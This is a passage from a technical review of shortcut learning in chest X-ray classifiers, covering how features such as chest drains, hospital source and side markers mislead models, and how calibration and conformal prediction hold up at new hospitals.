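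False alarms can be even more confident if the feature tracked the label more closely in training. When 64% of patients with a drain have the disease, making the drain's contribution too large increases the penalty on the other 36%. If every training image with some feature is positive, there are no healthy examples to limit that feature's contribution, and training can keep increasing it. A healthy patient with the feature may then get a predicted probability of disease close to 1.

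### Hospitals, drains and side markers

Early evidence concerned a broader shortcut, the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with ChestX-ray14 images from the NIH. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images.

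The network could easily have used this shortcut. A separate network trained to identify the source of an image was right for more than 99.9% of the radiographs from each of the two hospitals. It could identify the hospital from many regions of the image, including those with the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

Zech and colleagues also tested this effect by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals. A network trained with a roughly tenfold difference in rates did better on new images pooled from both hospitals than one trained with equal rates, but no better on images from Indiana. The extra accuracy came from associating one hospital with more pneumonia.

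A radiologist reviewing the mistakes of a CheXNet replica noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*). The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its precision was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without.

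These figures aren't quite consistent. If both groups had been compared with the same negative images, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two, about 0.91. But *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) also found a gap. It trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and compared pneumothoraces with and without drains against the same 300 negative images, none of which showed a drain. AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without on CheXpert, and 0.81 and 0.66 on ChestX-ray14. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised all the scores but narrowed the CheXpert gap only from 0.10 to 0.08.

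Many COVID-19 classifiers were trained in nearly the worst conditions for shortcut learning. To work quickly, developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a classifier using 408 positive images, mostly figures from publications and websites, and the negative images in ChestX-ray14. It lost about half its performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

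They then edited images to see which features the network was using. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative radiograph lowered the positive image's logit by 5.63 and raised the negative image's by 13.85, far larger changes than swapping random patches of the same size usually produced. A rise of 13.85 would take a logit from −7 to 6.85, or a probability from 0.001 to 0.999. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised its logit by 6.57. These numbers come from individual images and don't measure the average effect.

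Testing at another hospital doesn't reliably expose a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays at outside hospitals as well. If sicker patients have bedside X-rays at both hospitals, a classifier that relies on the bedside view will pass the external test.

### Seventeen probes inside MedCLIP

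Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for shortcuts inside MedCLIP, a model that learned to match chest X-rays with medical text. They kept its image network, a ResNet-50, fixed and attached 17 probes, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the final averaging step. A probe is a very small classifier that averages the feature maps at its position and tries to predict the disease from a weighted sum of those averages. Together, the probes show how the prediction develops from the first layers to the last.

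The design builds on work by Boland and colleagues, who planted artificial shortcuts in training images. Faint noise across the whole image made networks confident in their early layers, while a small red square made them confident in later layers. Pedersen and colleagues expected real scanners to have an effect like the noise and real drains to have an effect like the square. They trained the probes three times, once for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14 and once each for cardiomegaly and pneumothorax on PadChest. Their confidence scale measures distance from a probability of 0.5, so a score of 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of 0.91.

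For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, average confidence stayed low until block 13. It then climbed to between 0.85 and 0.91 for images with a pneumothorax but stayed below 0.75 for the others. Among the images without a pneumothorax, those with a drain ended with higher confidence.

The late rise in confidence matches the red square result, but it is weak evidence that the network used drains as a shortcut. Confidence rose for pneumothorax images with and without drains, as it would if the later layers recognised the disease. The difference between negative images with and without drains is more suggestive, but a confident "present" and a confident "absent" count the same in this measure, so we can't tell from it whether drains made false alarms more likely.

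PadChest images came from two scanner manufacturers in almost equal numbers. In the training images, cardiomegaly was about equally common on both (8.7% and 9.3%), so the scanner gave little clue to the diagnosis. But pneumothorax was more than seven times as common on Philips machines, with 219 cases against 29 on the other make. Confidence rose early, at block 3, only for pneumothorax. For cardiomegaly it rose a little at blocks 4 to 6 and again at block 13, and it ended at about the same level for both scanners.

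A scanner shortcut would produce that pattern, but there are other explanations. Only 0.4% of the PadChest images had a pneumothorax, and a probe can become confident early by predicting "absent" every time. The test set had only four pneumothorax cases from the other manufacturer, Imaging Dynamics. Its images also had an "R" in the corner, so Pedersen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the clue was spread across the image or confined to one spot.

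The final probe's AUROC for pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14 was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier studies. But the comparison was probably different. The researchers divided the negative images by drain status too, and seem to have ranked positives with drains against negatives with drains. When every image in a comparison has a drain, the drain can't improve the ranking, however much the network relies on it. In the CheXpert test described above, no negative image had a drain, so the drain could improve the ranking as much as possible.

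The drain labels are also unreliable. People labelled drains in the pneumothorax images, but a network trained on those images labelled the negative ones. It reported a drain in 46% of the negative test images, which seems very high even though doctors also drain effusions. It also missed drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found a visible drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. A small gap could therefore mean that MedCLIP relies little on drains or that the two groups were badly mixed.

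The probes were also poorly calibrated in all three tasks, which a high AUROC didn't reveal. Their predicted probabilities didn't match how often the disease occurred.

### Finding shortcuts nobody has named

The most direct check is subgroup testing, which means labeling the test images for a suspected feature and comparing error rates on images with and without it. This works well for drains, but Halimi and colleagues point out that testing by recorded categories such as age or sex misses any cause that nobody recorded.

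A radiologist can instead look through the errors for a pattern, as happened with the drain, or a program can group the images automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax images by the values in one of the network's last layers. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing the two might well have noticed the difference. The same method barely separated the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. Clustering can find only differences that the network's features preserve, and Halimi and colleagues note that training tends to remove variation that doesn't help with the task.

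Another approach tests the dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that are each built to detect one kind of shortcut. If a detector can separate COVID-19 images from the rest, any classifier trained on the dataset could use the same shortcut. The detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

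Counterfactual images can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. A generative model redraws a patient's radiograph as it might look with a disease, and a person checks what else has changed. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on about half a million radiographs and also used its internal features for diagnosis. When they shifted those features towards a disease, the redrawn images sometimes gained drainage tubes, catheters or the wires that close the breastbone after surgery.

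Three radiologists then looked for these features in real radiographs and found treatment-related ones in 82% of images labelled with heart failure but only 17% of those labelled with pneumothorax. The pneumothorax figure is far below the 80% with drains in the CheXNet test, so a classifier can gain much more from a shortcut in some datasets than in others.

Other diseases can act as shortcuts too. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) added one finding at a time to normal radiographs and ran four existing classifiers on the edited images. Scores rose for findings that the researchers hadn't added. In Ark+, the foundation model least affected, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. A network can learn these associations from hospital data because sick patients often have several findings at once.

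Some of those higher scores may have been correct, because the editing tool often enlarged the heart when the prompt asked for something else. For most findings, this happened in 35% to 50% of images. The tool may also leave traces that are invisible to people but that a classifier can detect. The two radiologists who checked the images judged 93% of them realistic, but they saw no real radiographs for comparison.

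### Remedies that need the shortcut's name

Most remedies require someone to identify the shortcut first. For example, methods that train a network to do better on the subgroup where it performs worst assume that developers know the subgroups or can approximate them (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026).

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) tested what a clinician's knowledge could add. A clinician warned a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, that drains might mislead a pneumothorax classifier. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent trained a drain detector on a small labelled set and used it to label the rest. It then balanced the training images across the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, and trained the network so that its features would carry less information about drains.

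| Test images without drains | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Hospital in Nagoya, Japan | 0.701 | 0.898 |

These gains are the best evidence that the change helped untreated patients. Two other results are easier to misread. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains played no role. The share of missed cases that came from images without drains fell from 84% to 32%, but this share can also fall because the network misses more treated patients. The final classifier detected 55% of pneumothoraces with drains and 68% of those without, so it still missed about a third of the untreated cases at its default threshold.

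Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, left the network alone and corrected its output. They start from the same point as the worked example: a classifier trained in the usual way learns a different base rate for patients with and without drains. Their remedy moves both groups to a common rate. If π_g is the share of a group that has a pneumothorax and π* is the common rate, the new logit is

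z_new = z − ln(π_g / (1 − π_g)) + ln(π* / (1 − π*))

In the example, the collapsed lung had a logit of 2.58 with a drain and −1.75 without one. With a common rate of 10%, both logits become −0.20, a probability of 0.45, so the drain no longer affects the answer.

To test this, they trained classifiers on CheXpert images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases had none. They then made two test sets. In the aligned set, every pneumothorax case had a drain and no other case did. In the misaligned set, no pneumothorax case had a drain and every other case did.

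| Classifier | Aligned AUROC, before and after | Misaligned AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet scored healthy lungs with a drain higher for pneumothorax than collapsed lungs without one in 77% of pairs. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had already learned real signs of pneumothorax, but that its last step gave the drain more weight than those signs. After the correction, the two foundation models did better on the misaligned set than on the aligned one, possibly because the correction went too far and made a drain count against a pneumothorax.

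The method adjusts each group as a whole, so it generally leaves the ranking within a group unchanged. Among untreated patients alone, it does no more than a lower threshold would. It also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so a person or a program has to check every image. The alternative uses drain status only in training, where it penalises any difference in average score between patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. This worked almost as well for the DenseNet.

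All these results come from 100 test images per dataset, split between the two sets. Another classifier produced most of the CheXpert drain labels. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, but the researchers kept only its most confident labels.

### Remedies that don't start from a named shortcut

Developers can show the network where the disease is instead of listing the features to ignore. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) had radiologists draw boxes around the abnormalities in 34,501 radiographs, which is more annotation than most hospitals could afford. A network trained on the boxes detected fractures in PadChest with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for one trained only on yes-or-no labels. The two networks also had different designs and image sizes, so the boxes may not explain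 the whole difference.

Cooke and colleagues added their edited images to the ChestX-ray14 training data, which raised AUROC by 3% to 19% in internal tests and by 1% to 11% for five of six findings in external tests. But each edit added only one finding, and from this the network learned a new shortcut, underestimating a finding when another was present. The method also needs a list of findings and a generator that can draw each one convincingly.

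Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used a language model to judge which image features were shortcuts. They used 1,152 CheXpert radiographs, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so a network could match the labels by detecting either one. A fixed image network produced a representation of each radiograph, and a second network, a sparse autoencoder, broke that representation into 12,288 simpler features. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated the two halves. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled what each feature responded to and scored how likely it was to be a shortcut. It identified drains, heart-monitor electrodes, printed text and image borders as likely shortcuts.

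The next step turned the suspect features into a direction v, along which the network's description changes when those features appear. Training then added a second penalty to the usual one:

total penalty = usual penalty + λ × average of (effect of v on the logit)²

The number λ sets how strongly training discourages the classifier from using v. The network can still represent the drain, but the drain should have little effect on its answer.

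Fel and colleagues grouped images by whether they showed a drain and whether they showed a pneumothorax, then measured accuracy in the worst of the four groups. It was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of the new penalty matched or exceeded 56.0% when they covered several directions at once, perhaps because drains vary in position or because the language model had found other shortcuts.

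The method still used some knowledge of drains. The researchers computed the directions from 600 radiographs balanced by drain status and chose the settings on 100 validation patients with known drain labels. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Even the benchmark, balanced training, misclassified 44% of its worst group, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

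## Calibration and conformal prediction: what their promises mean at a new hospital

Calibration and conformal prediction change how a classifier expresses uncertainty without changing the network, whereas most remedies for shortcuts are meant to improve its answers. Calibration adjusts the probabilities until they match how often the finding occurs. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Developers usually fit both on labelled images from the hospital where they trained the network. At another hospital, the probabilities can stop matching how often the finding occurs, and the sets can contain the right answer less often than the chosen rate.

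### What calibration measures

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.9 have the finding.

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 radiographs for effusion. It gives 100 of them a probability of 0.90, and 90 of those patients have an effusion. It gives the other 900 a probability of 0.02, and 18 of those patients have one. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 it raises 10 false alarms with a confidence of 0.90 and misses 18 effusions with a confidence of 0.98. Its average confidence is 0.95 when it is wrong and 0.97 overall. A reader who knows the classifier is calibrated can expect about 2% of its "absent" answers to be wrong, but can't tell which ones.

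The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and weights each gap by the number of images:

ECE = sum over bins of (images in bin / all images) × |share correct − average confidence|

The weighting makes the error look small for rare findings. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with one image each, 20 have a pneumothorax. The classifier gives 980 patients a probability of 0.01, and 10 of them have the finding. It gives the other 20 a probability of 0.90, but only 10 of them have it. Half of these 20 alerts are wrong, and the predicted probability is 0.40 higher than the observed rate. But the 20 alerts make up only 2% of the images, so the ECE is about 0.008.

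The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the label:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

In the pneumothorax example, the Brier score is 0.018, only slightly better than the 0.020 from giving every patient a probability of 0.02 without looking at an image. A Brier score for a rare finding can look excellent on its own, so it means little without a comparison to that baseline.

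Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) that the ECE also depends on the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets. When a bin contains few images, the share of correct answers differs from the confidence by chance. Because the formula takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling.

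### Temperature scaling

The simplest adjustment divides every logit by one number, the temperature T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. To choose T, developers minimise the usual training penalty on labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. The penalty for one image changes with the scaled logit at a rate of p − y, so at the best temperature

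sum over images of z × (p − y) = 0

Suppose every calibration image has a logit of 2 or −2, and 93.2% of the resulting answers are right. Before scaling, the classifier's confidence is 0.88, which is too low. The equation holds when the confidence is 0.932, which corresponds to a logit of 2.62, so T = 2 / 2.62 = 0.764.

From then on, every logit of 2 becomes a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.88, whether or not the patient has an effusion. When the model misses an effusion with a logit of −2, its confidence in the wrong "absent" also rises from 0.88 to 0.93. If only 80% of answers with logits of 2 or −2 are right at a new hospital, 0.88 was already too high there, and the scaling raises it further. That hospital would need a temperature of 1.44 to lower the confidence to 0.80.

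Temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order of confidence, so a rule that refers the least confident tenth of the outputs for one finding will still refer the same images. But decisions at a threshold below 0.5 can change unless someone converts the threshold too. For example, a logit of −4 gives a probability of 0.018, which counts as "present" at the pneumothorax threshold of 0.0098. A temperature of 0.82 lowers that probability to 0.0076 and changes the answer to "absent".

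### From CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested how a temperature fitted at one hospital performs at another. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on 191,027 frontal images from CheXpert to detect pneumothorax and effusion. They fitted a temperature for each network and finding on CheXpert's validation images, then applied it unchanged to about 1,800 test images from MIMIC-CXR.

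| Network and finding | AUROC, CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | Temperature | ECE on MIMIC-CXR, before → after scaling | Confidence on errors, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 → 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.932 → 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 → 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
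| DenseNet, effusion | 0.926 → 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

AUROC fell by 7 to 13 points. Temperature scaling hardly changed the ECE, but confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases, a harm that checking only the ECE would have missed.

The four increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because they follow from the temperatures. All four temperatures are below 1, which raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong, whereas a temperature above 1 would have lowered it. The experiment showed that the networks were underconfident on CheXpert's validation images, so the fitted correction raised their confidence just before they were tested at a hospital where they ranked patients less well. Other networks are overconfident to begin with, as Pedersen and colleagues found with their MedCLIP probes.

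The temperatures were also estimated from only 202 validation images. At the 3.5% prevalence that Zhang and colleagues give for CheXpert, about seven of those images would show a pneumothorax, and a different seven might have produced a temperature on the other side of 1. The researchers used the same 202 images to choose the best version of each network, which tends to make the CheXpert results look better than they are. Radiologists labelled those images, whereas software labelled the MIMIC-CXR images, so label errors may account for part of the drop in AUROC.

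The pneumothorax results also show that a model with a low calibration error may still separate patients with and without the condition poorly. The ResNet's ECE was 0.080 on CheXpert and 0.022 on MIMIC-CXR, even though its ranking was worse on MIMIC-CXR. The DenseNet's Brier score on MIMIC-CXR was 0.057. About 5.9% of those patients had a pneumothorax label, so giving everyone a probability of 0.059 would have scored slightly better, at 0.056.

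### Recalibrating before and after the move

Developers can try to calibrate a classifier's probabilities for an unknown hospital. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ways to do this with 420 networks on eight tasks, including separating normal from diseased chests across CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For a single network, the most reliable method was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration images, about one for every ten, before fitting the temperature or a similar correction. The photographs have no correct chest diagnosis, so including them probably makes the fitted correction reduce confidence more. Calibration improved on shifted data but often got worse on data from the original source, including in the chest X-ray task.

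They also changed the training. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets, such as 0.975 and 0.025, and entropy regularisation adds a penalty for very confident outputs. Before any later correction, using both gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight datasets. Averaging the outputs of three networks and starting from a foundation model each improved calibration on both original and shifted data.

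Temperature scaling has a more basic limit. If a new machine adds 3 to every logit, division can't subtract it again. Platt scaling can, because it fits two numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

Shifts of this kind can be very large. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a DenseNet-121 with thresholds tuned on ChestX-ray14 saw its sensitivity for oedema fall from 0.424 on that dataset to 0.008 on CheXpert, although its AUROC there was above 0.82.

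In a 2026 study summarised in PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, Nazim-E-Alam tested a pneumonia classifier from Guangzhou, China, on children's X-rays from Bangladesh, before and after local recalibration. Its AUROC was 0.976 in Guangzhou and 0.798 in Bangladesh. Sensitivity at the original threshold fell from 95.1% to 6.2%, and the ECE in Bangladesh was 0.258 despite temperature scaling in Guangzhou. The threshold was an extreme probability, 0.99997, which made the drop in sensitivity worse. Platt scaling with 163 local labels raised sensitivity to 88.3% but lowered specificity from 99.9% to 47.9%. Platt scaling with a positive slope *a* preserves the ranking, and a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 makes it hard to achieve high sensitivity and high specificity together.

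Correcting only the probabilities may require fewer labels. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested temperature scaling on blood-cell images from a new scanner. A temperature fitted on the original scanner's images lowered the ECE only from 0.348 to 0.315, while one fitted with all the new scanner's labels lowered it to 0.070. Fitting on just 16 to 32 labelled images from the new scanner achieved most of that improvement. A rare chest finding would require many more, since 32 random radiographs may include no pneumothorax.

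### When the finding is rarer or more common

One kind of shift has an exact correction that needs no new images. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient has a finding are the odds before the X-ray multiplied by how much more often such an image occurs with the finding than without it:

odds after the image = π / (1 − π) × P(x | finding) / P(x | no finding)

Here π is the prevalence. If only the prevalence changes, from π to π′, the last factor stays the same, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the new prevalence term and divided by the old one. Kina and Petersen made the same correction for chest drains, grouping patients by whether they had a drain instead of by hospital.

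Suppose a classifier trained at a prevalence of 10% gives a probability of 0.50, which is odds of 1. The prior odds were 0.111, so the image multiplied them by 9. At a hospital with a prevalence of 2%, the prior odds are 0.0204, and multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.184, a probability of about 0.16. The correction subtracts 1.69 from every logit.

The adjustment lowers confidence in positive answers and raises it in negative ones. For the radiograph with a logit of 2, the predicted probability falls from 0.88 to 0.58. For a missed case with a logit of −2, it falls from 0.12 to 0.024, so confidence in the wrong answer, "absent", rises from 0.88 to 0.98. Even a correct adjustment can therefore make some errors harder to notice.

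The correction also depends on knowing the new prevalence. If it is 5% rather than 2%, the corrected probability should be 0.32, twice as high. Local prevalence can still be useful for choosing a threshold. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) compares thresholds on a benchmark of children's X-rays. With a threshold tuned on validation images, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.787. With one chosen from unlabelled test images and an assumed prevalence, it was 0.863, close to the 0.870 of the best possible threshold.

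The correction assumes that X-rays of patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and that X-rays of patients without it do too. A new tone curve or a different patient mix breaks that assumption. Wang and colleagues found that images were harder to classify when the patient's history already made the finding likely. A hospital with a higher prevalence may well have more such patients, so prevalence and appearance will often change together.

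### Right on average, wrong in pockets

With enough local labels, a hospital can test why the probabilities are wrong instead of assuming a cause. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran two TorchXRayVision classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, on ChestX-ray14. The average predicted probability of effusion was 16.1% for the first and 10.6% for the second, but only 3.97% of the images had an effusion label.

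They corrected both classifiers with isotonic regression, fitted on 12,322 labelled images. This method maps scores to observed frequencies using a step function that never decreases. Judged by the average prediction, the recalibration worked on 9,241 new patients, since both classifiers predicted an average of 4.0% and the observed rate was 3.9%.

Next they looked for errors that cancelled out. Using separate images, they grouped patients by age, view and a third classifier's image features. Their method put patients together if the same characteristics predicted effusion for them. They fixed these groups, which they called pockets, before measuring any errors.

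| Group | Patients | Error of CheXpert classifier | Error of MIMIC-CXR classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,241 | +0.05 points | +0.09 points |
| Pocket where effusion was common | 257 | −27.6 points | −23.0 points |
| Pocket of mostly bedside (AP) views | 376 | +8.0 points | +5.4 points |
| Largest pocket, where effusion was rare | 2,074 | +1.3 points | +1.4 points |

The CheXpert classifier underestimated the effusion rate among 257 patients by 27.6 points. It therefore predicted about 71 fewer effusions than were labelled, a shortfall equal to roughly a fifth of all labelled effusions in the sample. Small overestimates for thousands of other patients hid this shortfall. The effusion labels came from text mining, so some of the gap could reflect labelling habits instead of missed disease. But the two classifiers were trained on data from different hospitals and erred in the same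 direction in all three pockets.

Modenesi and colleagues suggest sending new images that fall into such a pocket for review, or recalibrating within it. The method needs a lot of data. For more than half of the women's images, the pockets were too small to test whether errors differed between women and men.

### Split conformal prediction

Calibration gives a probability that may be inaccurate. Split conformal prediction adds a guarantee that holds no matter how poor the classifier is.

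1. Collect n labelled images that the network hasn't trained on.
2. For each one, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Choose the error rate α to allow, and find the position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position k as the cutoff q.
5. For a new image, report every answer whose own score is at most q, which means every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

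If nine calibration images have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and the allowed error rate is 20%, then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8 and q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.60. The system therefore reports every answer with a probability of at least 0.40. A patient with an effusion probability of 0.88 gets the set {present}. A patient with a probability of 0.55 gets {present, absent}, because "absent" has a probability of 0.45. If q were 0.30, an answer would need a probability of at least 0.70, so the second patient's set would be empty.

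Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 80%. If the new patient's score comes from the same source as the nine others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all the scores are ranked. It is therefore among the lowest eight with a probability of 8/10, and in that case it is no higher than q, so the set contains the correct answer.

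A weak classifier needs larger prediction sets to meet the guarantee. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that more accurate models were more likely to give smaller sets. When there are only two possible answers, giving a set that contains both is the same as abstaining.

Coverage can therefore be misleading about the cases that get a single answer. Suppose the prediction sets for 1,000 patients have 90% coverage, and 600 of those sets contain both answers. Those 600 can't be wrong, so all 100 errors fall among the other 400 patients. A quarter of the single answers are wrong, even though coverage is exactly 90%.

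A radiograph also has many findings. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) describes a separate cutoff for each of 11 conditions, each with a 90% target. If the errors were independent, all 11 sets would be correct for only 31% of images.

### Coverage for everyone is not coverage for each group

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new one leaves their joint probability unchanged. Random draws from one group of patients satisfy this, but repeated images of the same patients don't, because one difficult patient can contribute dozens of similar scores. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) therefore kept only the first study from each patient in the MIMIC-CXR test set, which reduced 3,269 studies to 293.

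Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only for average coverage across all patients. If coverage is 95% for 800 patients X-rayed standing and 70% for 200 X-rayed at the bedside, overall coverage is 90%. You, Ou and Shi's *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* reports a similar gap in intensive-care records, with coverage of 90% overall but 82% among patients with few missing measurements.

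Coverage can also differ by diagnosis. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% overall coverage on PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class collection of small chest X-ray images, but 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other. The gap can be much wider for a rare finding. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax and their prediction sets all omit it, overall coverage can still be 98%.

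Correcting for prevalence first doesn't solve this. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) applied this correction to lung cancer patients, then chose one conformal cutoff for all of them. When events are rare, patients without an event largely determine that cutoff, so overall coverage can stay near its target while coverage for patients with an event falls well below it.

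The remedy is class-conditional, or Mondrian, conformal prediction, which computes one cutoff from the patients who have the finding and another from those who don't. Each class then needs its own calibration cases, at least nine for 90% coverage. With fewer, the formula puts the cutoff beyond the last calibration score, so every prediction set has to include that class. *MultiCaRe-Thorax* (Abu Jassar, Almalkawi and colleagues, 2026) had eight test cases of congenital heart disease, so a calibration set with the same number would be one short.

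Nine calibration cases are also only enough for the guarantee to hold on average over many possible calibration sets, and each hospital has just one set. Even with 100 cases and a target of 90%, its actual coverage will usually lie between about 84% and 95%.

### Coverage after a change of hospital

Suppose the classifier gives an effusion a logit of 1 at the first hospital, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. With the cutoff of 0.60 from the example, the prediction set is {present}. If a new machine lowers the logit by 2, the probability falls to 0.27 and the set becomes {absent}. The new set is wrong, but it contains only one label, as it would for an easy image. The system cannot detect that its 80% guarantee no longer applies.

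The 2025 and 2026 studies of chest X-ray classifiers at new hospitals mostly measured AUROC, thresholds and calibration error, so evidence about conformal coverage comes mainly from other kinds of medical images. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage met its target on data from the original source but missed it after a shift in the images. Coverage also missed its target when the class proportions changed, even with images from the original source.

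A new hospital has plenty of unlabelled images, but *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that these alone can't, in general, restore coverage if the sets are to be useful and valid for every class. Suppose a certain haze at the base of the lung means effusion at one new hospital and old scarring at another. Both could have exactly the same collection of images, so no method could tell the hospitals apart without labels. The sets for these images would have to contain both answers to be valid at both hospitals.

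Developers can avoid the problem if either of two assumptions holds. The first, which the prevalence correction also relies on, is that the disease looks the same at both hospitals and only its prevalence differs. The separate cutoffs for each class then remain valid. The second is that a given image is equally likely to show disease at either hospital, but some kinds of image are more common at the new one. Developers can then give those kinds more weight in the calibration set. They can't confirm either assumption from unlabelled images.

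Local labels make both assumptions unnecessary, but recalibrating with them can reveal how poorly the classifier distinguishes between diagnoses. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* tested class-conditional prediction sets on retinal scans from other sites. For one network, sets built with the original site's cutoffs included the correct answer in only 75.4% of cases at a new site, although 94.8% of the sets contained a single answer. After recalibration with 10% of the new site's labels, the sets included the correct answer in 95.4% of cases, but only 20.7% contained a single answer.

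## Ranking outputs by confidence, and whether heatmaps help

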